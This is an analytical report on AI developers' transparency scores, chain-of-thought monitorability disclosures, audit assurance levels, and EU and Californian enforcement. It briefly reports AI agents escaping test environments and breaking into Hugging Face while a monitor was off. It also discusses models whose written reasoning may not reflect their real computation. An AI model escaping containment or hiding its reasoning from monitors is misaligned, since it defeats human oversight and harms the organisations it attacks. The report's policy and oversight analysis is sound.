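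Reed and colleagues helped to write STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks. Two of them independently marked most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of Google's tests. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. They chose three of the more detailed reports available, so other companies' reports at the time were probably less detailed. All three models are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving in detail. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a yes on a checklist can leave out than of how these companies report today.

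*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies a similar idea to benchmarks in general, using 28 fields to measure how completely a benchmark is documented. Some fields score 0 or 1, and those with several parts score the fraction filled in. The overall score is the average across all fields, so a benchmark with 20 complete fields, four half-complete and four empty would score 22/28, or 79%. Unlike the FMTI, this method gives credit for partial answers, and it also shows readers how many fields are entirely missing. But it only checks whether a field is filled in, so a wrong entry raises the score as much as a correct one.

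### Whether the tested model is the released one

Developers often keep training a model or change its safeguards between testing and release, and they may update it again after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

The FMTI covers parts of this problem. Every company publishes a log of changes to its model, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Another indicator covers quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. A company that tests the full-precision model and serves customers a compressed one may be reporting scores for a model its customers never use. A company can earn all of these points without stating which version produced the results in its system card, whereas STREAM requires that information for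 each test.

### What outside testers could see and say

Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Companies could earn a separate point for naming the outside organisations that tested the model before release, and the published totals imply that only IBM and Writer earned it.

Naming an evaluator is useful because readers then know whom to ask, but they still don't know what the evaluator was able to do. One evaluator might have two days with the public version of a model, while another is free to publish whatever it finds and has two months with a version without safeguards. If the companies that hired them disclosed only the evaluators' names, both would get the same credit. Companies can influence these terms, which affect how much a favourable result is worth.

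STREAM covers only some of this, including how much time the company allowed for interpreting results and whether anyone disagreed about them. McCaslin and colleagues also mention a proposal for "audit cards", on which evaluators would report the access, computing power and independent review behind their findings.

### Whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second AI model, called a monitor, read this text and raise an alarm if the first model appears to be planning something harmful. Developers earn a point on the FMTI for letting users see the chain of thought, but no indicator covers whether it reliably reflects what the model is doing.

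Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators for this. In November 2026 they published an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about each one, based on system cards and research up to mid-October:

| Indicator | What the developer should disclose | Mark for each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Terms on which qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check whether the model's design lets it reason without writing | Partial |
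| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation behind the answer | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full |

Uplift is the increase in the share of harmful acts a monitor catches when it can read a model's reasoning as well as watch its actions. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from actions alone and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the uplift shrinks towards zero, either the reasoning has become less informative or monitors have become better at judging actions alone.

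Faithfulness is harder to measure, and Davies and Bearman want developers to run several tests. A tester can plant a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. If it doesn't, the model may have written its reasoning to justify an answer it had already reached. A tester can also alter the written steps to see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model depends on them. Finally, a tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, that suggests the exact words carried information a human reader would miss.

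Davies and Bearman conclude that developers could feasibly report on all five indicators, because at least one company has already reported on each. Their own marks give only limited support for this, since on four of the five indicators no company made a full disclosure. Some full disclosures may be hard to make because companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's architecture secret, and competitors could use its raw reasoning to train their own models.

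A partial mark also covers very different amounts of disclosure. It can mean that a company covered only one method or subject area, published only a summary, or put its results in a research paper instead of a system card. Google DeepMind got a partial mark for naturalness, although it reports legibility in the form that Davies and Bearman recommend. It also got one for faithfulness, although it doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports and has mainly covered the subject in separate research. Because all three companies got identical marks, the audit can't show which is most open.

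Despite the full marks for uplift, the companies' figures are not comparable because each company used different tasks and measures. The results also come mainly from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

Choosing the indicators also took a good deal of judgement. For the original version of the paper, one researcher scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative they were and how easily outsiders could verify them, and a second reviewed the scores. The two researchers defined only what a 1 and a 5 meant. About ten other researchers, some of them from AI companies, commented on the results, but nobody scored the candidates independently.

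A developer can score well on disclosure while reporting a bad result. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. The disclosure drew public criticism and gave outsiders a warning they would not otherwise have had, but it did not make the model's reasoning easier to monitor.

The five indicators also leave out whether a company runs its monitor on all the activity that matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught them but was not running at the time.

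## What changes in scores over time show, and how companies respond

The average FMTI score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. These averages come from three different groups of companies. The researchers also changed who supplied the answers after 2023 and most of the questions after 2024. The average would therefore have changed even if every company had kept publishing the same information. Stanford HAI nonetheless announced the 2025 result under a headline about declining transparency, and Stanford University (2025) said the result showed an urgent need for policy intervention.

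### The rise in 2024

The 2024 edition kept the 2023 questions and marking standards, but companies now wrote the answers themselves. About two-thirds of the rise in scores came from facts they released in doing so. The change in which companies were scored made little difference. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, about a point less than the eight returning companies, which gained 19 points on average.

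The researchers assessed the same model both times for three of the eight developers. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 for Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 for GPT-4. AI21 couldn't change how it had built Jurassic-2, so its 50 extra points came mainly from disclosing more about it. Bommasani and colleagues report that the company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the exercise, and that roughly half of its 75 points rested on new information. The remaining dozen or so of the 50 extra points would then come from facts that the researchers had missed in 2023 or that AI21 had published in the meantime.

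The rise was also uneven across subjects. The share of points that companies earned rose from 17% to 51% on computing power, but fell from 20% to 7% on outside access to training data. On data labour it rose from 17% to 50%, but the 50% figure includes three of the 14 developers that had said they used no workers from outside their own organisations. The other 11 earned 36%. In the paper that reported the 21-point rise, Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that transparency in the field had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

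### The fall in 2025

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Sum | 498 | 443 | −55 |
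| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

These nine fell by 6.1 points on average, while the published average fell by 17.2. The difference comes from the companies that left and joined:

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that the 2025 edition did not score | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Replace the other nine companies' 2024 scores with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
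| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Changes in which companies were scored therefore account for 11.1 points of the 17.2-point drop, or nearly two-thirds. The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. There was good reason to include them, since an index of prominent developers would look odd without DeepSeek. But adding a secretive company lowers the average even if no company discloses less than before.

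The average score fell by 6.1 points and the median change was Google's six-point loss, but the companies' scores moved far apart. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the average for the other seven fell from 54 to 39.4.

The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from 35.8 to 53.8, then fell to 43. Their order has almost reversed. Meta and OpenAI ranked highest among them in 2023 and now rank lowest, while AI21 Labs, which then ranked above only Amazon, is now first.

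### What the new questions did to the scores

The returning companies also faced a largely different test in 2025, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. A company's score could therefore fall even if it disclosed as much as before. For example, Anthropic's partial answer on basic model properties, which covered only inputs and outputs, earned no points in 2025. The same answer would have earned two points in 2024, when input and output were separate indicators. That is a large difference given that Anthropic's total fell by only five points.

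Companies earned 89% of the points on capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025. One of the four new capabilities indicators concerns the overlap between training and test data, which no company disclosed. Without that indicator, the 2025 figure would be 54%. Some of the remaining drop is probably because companies were required to list the capabilities they had trained for instead of describing them in general terms.

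Other changes made points easier to earn, such as giving credit for naming a supplier that holds the missing information. Writer gained 11 of its 16 extra points in the downstream domain, where a company can most often earn a point by stating that it lacks a practice or a piece of information. So some of Writer's improvement may also come from the rules.

The fairest comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators, which give 81 pairs of marks for the nine returning companies. Wan and colleagues discuss individual answers but give no total for those pairs. Anyone could add up the public marks, though nine indicators would be a small sample of what the index covers. Without that total, it is unclear how much of the 6.1-point fall is due to harder indicators and how much to companies disclosing less.

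### What companies stopped disclosing

Comparing individual answers gives firmer evidence that some companies did disclose less:

| Company | Subject | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| AI21 Labs | Computation, energy and carbon emissions for training | 6 × 10²³ operations, 570,000–760,000 kWh, 200–300 tonnes | None |
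| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but not how many chips |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Notice to customers, and time to switch | No public protocol, but a "lifecycle stage" for each model |

(The 2025 paper prints AI21's carbon figure as 2–300 tonnes, apparently a slip for the 200–300 in the 2024 paper.)

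Each of these companies declined to give the equivalent fact about a newer model, though none retracted its earlier answer. A customer considering AI21's Jamba 1.6 can't work out how much energy was used to train it from the figures for Jurassic-2. Instead of giving figures for Jamba 1.6, AI21 wrote that its computing suppliers had sustainability and carbon-offset programmes.

Some of these losses matter more than others. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was already widely known, so removing that answer took away little information. Meta's new answer is in some ways more informative than its old one. Multiplying the 7.38 million chip-hours by the H100's rated power of 700 watts gives about 5.2 million kWh, a rough upper estimate of the electricity the chips used. But readers can't tell how large a cluster Meta had, because the same total could mean 16,000 chips running for 19 days or 32,000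 running for ten.

Meta's other omissions are harder to defend. Its Llama 2 technical report listed the kinds of content the model should not produce, including help with crime, hateful material and unqualified medical advice. For Llama 4, Meta published neither a technical report nor such a list. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, their objectives and its instructions to the people who create data. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans a user. The o3 system card has much less on enforcement.

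A company can also give a vaguer answer without losing a point. In 2024 AI21 said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between the two makers, and its score for the question stayed the same.

Wan and colleagues also count Mistral's move from an open-weight model to a closed one as a regression. But Mistral chose the open-weight model for assessment, while the researchers chose the closed one. Mistral also released the weights of Large 3 in the month the index came out.

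Companies seem to have become more open about at least one subject, how they protect model weights from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House had published nothing adequate about this. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing it, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of the disclosures. The two counts cover different companies and use different standards. Still, Google and Anthropic both answered the question, although each had cited security as a reason for not answering others.

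### Who still takes part

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of companies that sent reports fell from 14 to seven, and the share of invited companies that agreed fell from 74% to 30%. The drop in the share overstates the loss of cooperation, because the researchers invited many companies in 2025 that had never sent a report. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted that year. Eleven of those had sent a report in 2024, and seven did so again. None of the other 11 agreed.

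The four that dropped out were Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. Wan and colleagues say they can't tell whether Anthropic put in more or less effort than the year before, since it still discussed its scores with them. The other three participants from 2024 (Adept, Aleph Alpha and the BigCode group) are not among the 22 named. The researchers left out developers that had released no foundation model in 2025, so part of the fall may be because fewer companies were eligible.

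The reasons companies gave for declining, such as being too busy, are hard to check. The reasons companies gave for taking part may be more revealing. Some told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they told their customers much more than they could tell the public. Such a company may see little benefit in a public report, since its customers already have the information.

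Companies can also take part but refuse to answer some questions. If no refusal earned a point, refusals account for about half of the points that three companies missed: 33 of 61 for Amazon, 30 of 59 for Google and 27 of 54 for Anthropic. The companies missed the rest because the public information fell short of the standard.

Anthropic explained all 27 of its refusals with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary. Google sometimes gave reasons specific to the question, such as the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact. It said it supported the method for counting computation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but would not publish the result. It argued that rivals could combine the figure with other facts to work out Google's approach.

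Readers can weigh that argument. For instance, IBM and Writer both published the figure, though neither competes with Google's most advanced models, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's standard sentence gives them no argument to assess, but it is still an improvement on some earlier reports, in which companies left questions blank.

The scores of the largest American developers have also moved closer together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all now members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 12 and 54 in 2023, between 41 and 60 in 2024, and between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

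Amazon's change in score fits this, since the company came last in 2023 and then gained 29 points. But extreme scores tend to move towards the middle anyway, and the researchers know of no evidence that the group coordinates its members' answers. Companies with similar totals also don't always disclose similar information. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85% of the indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70%.

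### IBM's 95 and the charge of paperwork

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. The company gained 12 points upstream, six in the model domain and 13 downstream, and it earned six of its points by disclosing things that no other company did. Besides the two points on evaluation, it missed one each on usage data, the model's impact and acceptable use. IBM had replaced a closed flagship model with an open-weight one, which makes some points easier to earn, but that can't be the main reason for its gain because AI21 Labs made the same switch and its score fell.

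IBM's habit of copying the format of the template's example answers raises an objection based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A company that has both the questions and the model answers can have a team write 100 passing answers. Its score will rise sharply even if it is no more open about anything the questions don't cover.

IBM also has a commercial reason to score well, since it advertises its Granite models to businesses as offering "enterprise-grade trust". That makes transparency-washing a concern too. Bommasani and colleagues note that critics have accused digital platforms of giving the public less insightful information instead of facts that people could act on.

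A company that copies the form of a good answer from a template still has to supply the facts. IBM, for example, put the cost of its model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding the right training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. The common format also helps readers compare companies. Writer, the only other company to give a cost, estimated $7–8 million, including about $6 million for computing.

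An answer that could hardly turn out to be false is a better sign of empty paperwork than a borrowed format. Wan and colleagues include Google among the seven companies that disclosed the stages of a model's release. In the passage they quote, which begins "As appropriate", Google explains that deployment "may start with testing internally" before the model goes to trusted testers and then to some users. Almost any release would fit that description. By contrast, if IBM's model had really cost $30 million, a leaked budget could prove IBM's answer about the cost wrong.

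Precise answers can also mislead if they describe a different model. For its risk evaluation, IBM listed scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information. In the passage Wan and colleagues quote, these scores appear under the heading Granite 3.0, but the flagship model they assessed was Granite 3.3. IBM may have given newer results elsewhere, but these figures don't describe the flagship.

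A checklist also gives companies no reason to go beyond the standard. Allison-Hope and Wallace praise a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 for governments, security teams and other AI developers. Among other cases, it describes a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. The FMTI has one indicator on whether a company discloses misuse incidents, and a report this detailed can score no higher on it than a much thinner one that just meets the standard.

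The objection is therefore stronger against checklists in general than against IBM. Whatever its motive, IBM disclosed facts that most of its competitors withheld.

### Whether being scored changes what companies do

When the index began, Bommasani said he hoped that seeing how they compared with competitors would motivate companies to become more open, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which covered technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression, offers some support. Kogen found that the index had influenced companies and, as Bommasani and colleagues report, concluded that indices can be useful resources for social movements. This suggests that a ranking may have more effect when campaigners use it to pressure companies. But rewriting a privacy policy is often cheaper than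 raising wages or cutting electricity use.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own data by comparing companies already assessed with newcomers, as the face recognition auditors had done. In 2024, the AI companies that had been scored in 2023 were ahead of the newcomers by about a point, a much smaller lead than would be expected if being scored had made them more open.

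This is weak evidence against an effect, because the newcomers had volunteered, could read the 2023 questions in advance and could release new information while taking part. But it does mean the index lacks the kind of evidence that made the face recognition study persuasive.

The index has led companies to publish more information. In 2024 the 14 developers released a total of 233 pieces of new information, much of it in reports they wrote for the purpose, and some set up internal procedures for answering the questions. But such disclosures may not last. AI21 Labs and Writer both revealed their training emissions for the first time in 2024. A year later Writer earned every point on computing power, including the one for emissions, while AI21 gave no emissions figure for its new model. The disclosures also don't show that either company reduced its emissions.

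The index may also influence companies through legislation. Wan and colleagues say that it contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. They have an interest in showing that the index is influential, and Bommasani was also one of the 13 experts who wrote the code of practice that accompanies the Act. For 2025 the researchers matched their questions on training data to the summary that the EU requires, and they expect scores to rise as companies comply. Such a rise would benefit the public, but it would be evidence that the law works rather than that companies respond to being ranked.

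### Models and scores since May 2025

The 2025 scores describe the flagship models of May 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 for Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Llama 4 for Meta. By November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in a ranking of the most capable models, and Meta was selling a model called Muse Ember. A company's policies on privacy or acceptable use may carry over to its newer models, but its points for data, computing and testing do not, because those facts differ for every model.

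No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2026, so citations of it dated 2026 refer to the same scores.

*Silent Updates* (2026) is a newer, narrower scorecard of what companies disclose about their models after release. It scored nine providers in August 2026, and they earned 44.4% of the available points on average. OpenAI came first with 62.2%, although it was seventh in the 2025 FMTI, and Meta came last with about 22%. The questions differ too much from the FMTI's for these results to extend its trend, but Meta's last place suggests that its low score in 2025 was not just a product of that year's indicators.

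## How a company's disclosures could be verified

Website owners can check the name of a company's crawler against their server logs, but they can't check the AI company Writer's figure for the electricity it used in training. The FMTI awards one point for each disclosure.

### What it takes to check an answer

Some disclosures are about things anyone can inspect, such as a published file or policy. Others are about how a model behaves, which anyone with access to the model can test. Many are about what happened inside the company, and only its records, staff or suppliers can confirm them. Ten of the indicators that Wan and colleagues used in 2025 show the range:

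| What the company discloses | How someone could check it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Download them | Public material |
| Terms of use | Read them | Public material |
| A bug bounty for AI flaws | Read the rules and report a flaw | Public material |
| The model's chain of thought | Ask a question and see whether the reasoning appears | Use of the model |
| Results of capability tests | Repeat them with the company's code and prompts | Use of the model |
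| The five largest public datasets | Compare the list with the training data | Internal records |
| Energy used in training | Read the meters or the electricity bills | Internal records |
| Cost of building the model | Examine the accounts | Internal records |
| Train-test overlap | Search the training data for the test questions | Internal records |
| Misuse incidents | Compare the published cases with the company's own log | Internal records |

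One indicator can combine different kinds of claims. Anyone can read a company's policy on deleting users' data, but finding out whether it deletes conversations on schedule requires access to its systems.

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can check its claims about that data by counting the tokens or searching for test questions. If the data isn't published, using the model can still cast doubt on those claims. A model that reproduces long passages from a novel was probably trained on that text, even if the developer's list of sources omits it. But a model's failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that the text wasn't used.

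Companies disclose least about the things that are hardest to check. All 13 companies published their terms of use in 2025, but only two gave the cost of their model and none disclosed train-test overlap. So when a company says more about how it built its model, readers have to take more on trust. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, most of which depend on internal records, while Anthropic earned three. IBM's score of 95 therefore includes many more claims that outsiders can't check than Anthropic's 46 does. This isn't a reason for companies to disclose less, but it means the highest-ranked companies have the most claims that need verifying.

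### What an auditor could conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
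| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, computing records, part of the training data, and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
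| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it had tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They describe the costs as rough estimates. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 within months if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

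An AAL-1 audit would do little to verify Writer's electricity figure, because the auditor would get written statements about training and would have to trust them, much as the FMTI's markers do. At AAL-2, the auditor could use records of how Writer allocated its chips to find an error in the number of training days. Ruling out a large training run that Writer hadn't mentioned would take an AAL-3 audit.

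Sampling could help with training data. Suppose the hypothetical company Harrow AI trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 20 billion, or 0.133%, came from pirated books. If an auditor reads n short passages drawn at random, the chance that at least one comes from those books is

1 − (1 − 0.00133)ⁿ

The chance that a random sample includes at least one passage from the books is about 74% for 1,000 passages and 98% for 3,000, so even a small source is hard to hide. But the auditor has to draw the sample, because if Harrow chooses the passages, the auditor may never see the books. The auditor would also need Harrow's download or purchase records to learn how it got the books, since a pirated novel contains the same words as a purchased one.

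These audits would cover only part of the FMTI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Data workers' pay, electricity use and copyright fall largely outside that list. An auditor might also examine training data or computing records for signs of danger without checking whether the company had described them accurately to the public.

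The audits would also cover more of a company than the FMTI, which scores one flagship model. A company may have internal models with fewer safeguards, or special versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about the best-controlled system can give a false impression of the company, so they want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, whereas in the FMTI a refusal usually just loses the company a point.

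### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's money or goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The collapse of each company exposed failures by its financial auditors.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has set minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and also covers access and resources. SecureBio, a member that helped write the standard, says it tests models in a form as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. It has also published reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to do so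 again where it considers this necessary and helpful.

The non-profit evaluator Transluce, for example, follows the standard in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

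Transluce could truthfully say that no AI company funds it, although 38% of its revenue came from people who worked for two of the companies it might evaluate. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it accepts no money that would give a donor editorial control. These rules address individual conflicts and direct interference, but the organisation still has an interest in keeping its donors. The figures contain no evidence that donors have influenced its findings, and readers can take the donations into account only because Transluce published them.

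Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to pay evaluators, which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would start. Evaluators would then depend less on the company they were assessing, but still on the industry as a whole. Their independence would also depend on who chose them and whether a company could withdraw its money after a bad report.

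### What companies must tell European regulators

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give the public a summary of their training data. They must also keep other documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation must include the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, the computation used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with it, provides a standard form for this information. Companies that sign the code give the regulators' part of the form to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, only when it asks. The code encourages them to consider publishing the information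 but doesn't require it. Signatories with the most advanced models also send the AI Office reports on the models' risks.

Regulators can therefore obtain facts that several companies refused to give the FMTI. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the Commission can ask for documents and other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

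An incomplete list of datasets, such as one that omitted Harrow's pirated books, could still earn an FMTI point. If Harrow sent the same list to the AI Office in reply to a request for all its sources, the AI Office could fine the company, but it would first have to discover the omission.

The Act allows the Commission to evaluate models through the interface that customers use or by further technical means, including source code. Draft rules specified access to model weights, to the computers that run the model, and to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this access in its April comments on the draft, arguing that some serious risks can't be found from outside and that clear rules would reduce legal disputes over access.

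The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten companies had received requests about safety and about 20 had received requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her breakdown suggests that the Commission's figure of more than 30 companies covered both subjects, although Mondaq applies it only to the requests about training data.

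OpenAI and Anthropic may face the first formal investigations. Both disclosed in July that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January, citing people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. These cases concern how the companies managed risk, so they may not test whether a company's documentation is accurate.

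People inside a company may be the best source on what its disclosures leave out. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. An author who suspects that a training data summary omits her books belongs to neither group, and the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the rules on models.

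### False statements under Californian law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

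According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an employee who repeats a colleague's honest mistake, but the state may therefore need evidence of what the company knew.

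The law covers a narrow range of claims. A company could face a penalty for misstating how it follows its safety framework, but probably not for giving a false figure for electricity use or data workers' pay. Smaller developers are exempt. AI21 Labs, for example, reported using less than a hundredth of the law's compute threshold to train Jurassic-2. Even for a company that only just qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

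Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so a customer or researcher who finds a false statement has to persuade that office to act. Employees, however, can directly sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting catastrophic risks.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. It still concerns disclosure, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping.

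Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta says the state can't tell how far the alleged violations extend because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal records that show whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate. Authors who sued Anthropic and Meta obtained internal records about training data this way.

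### Tying a claim to a particular model

Suppose Harrow publishes an excellent safety result. A customer would like to know that the model answering her questions is the one that earned it. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford argued, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), that there is no good way to tell at present. Cryptography and special features of computer chips could provide one:

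1. Harrow runs the file of model weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same string. By publishing the string, Harrow commits itself to those weights without revealing them.
2. An evaluator tests the model on a machine that calculates the string again, and publishes it with the results.
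3. When Harrow runs the model for customers, a security feature of the chip calculates the string for the weights it has loaded. The chip signs the string with a secret key from its manufacturer. This is hardware attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the strings. If they match, she is using the weights that the evaluator tested.

The signed record also has to cover the software around the model. The same weights can behave differently if Harrow removes a filter, changes the standing instructions or lets the model use new tools.

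Some chips already offer attestation, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes serious limits. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it manages the keys. The protection is weak against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a company that wanted to cheat would have in its own data centre. Systems at the time were also generally unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

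Other methods avoid some of these problems. A zero-knowledge proof mathematically proves that a computation used the committed weights, without revealing them. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, although researchers have been narrowing the gap. An auditor could also rerun a sample of a model's answers and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, but researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that deals with this.

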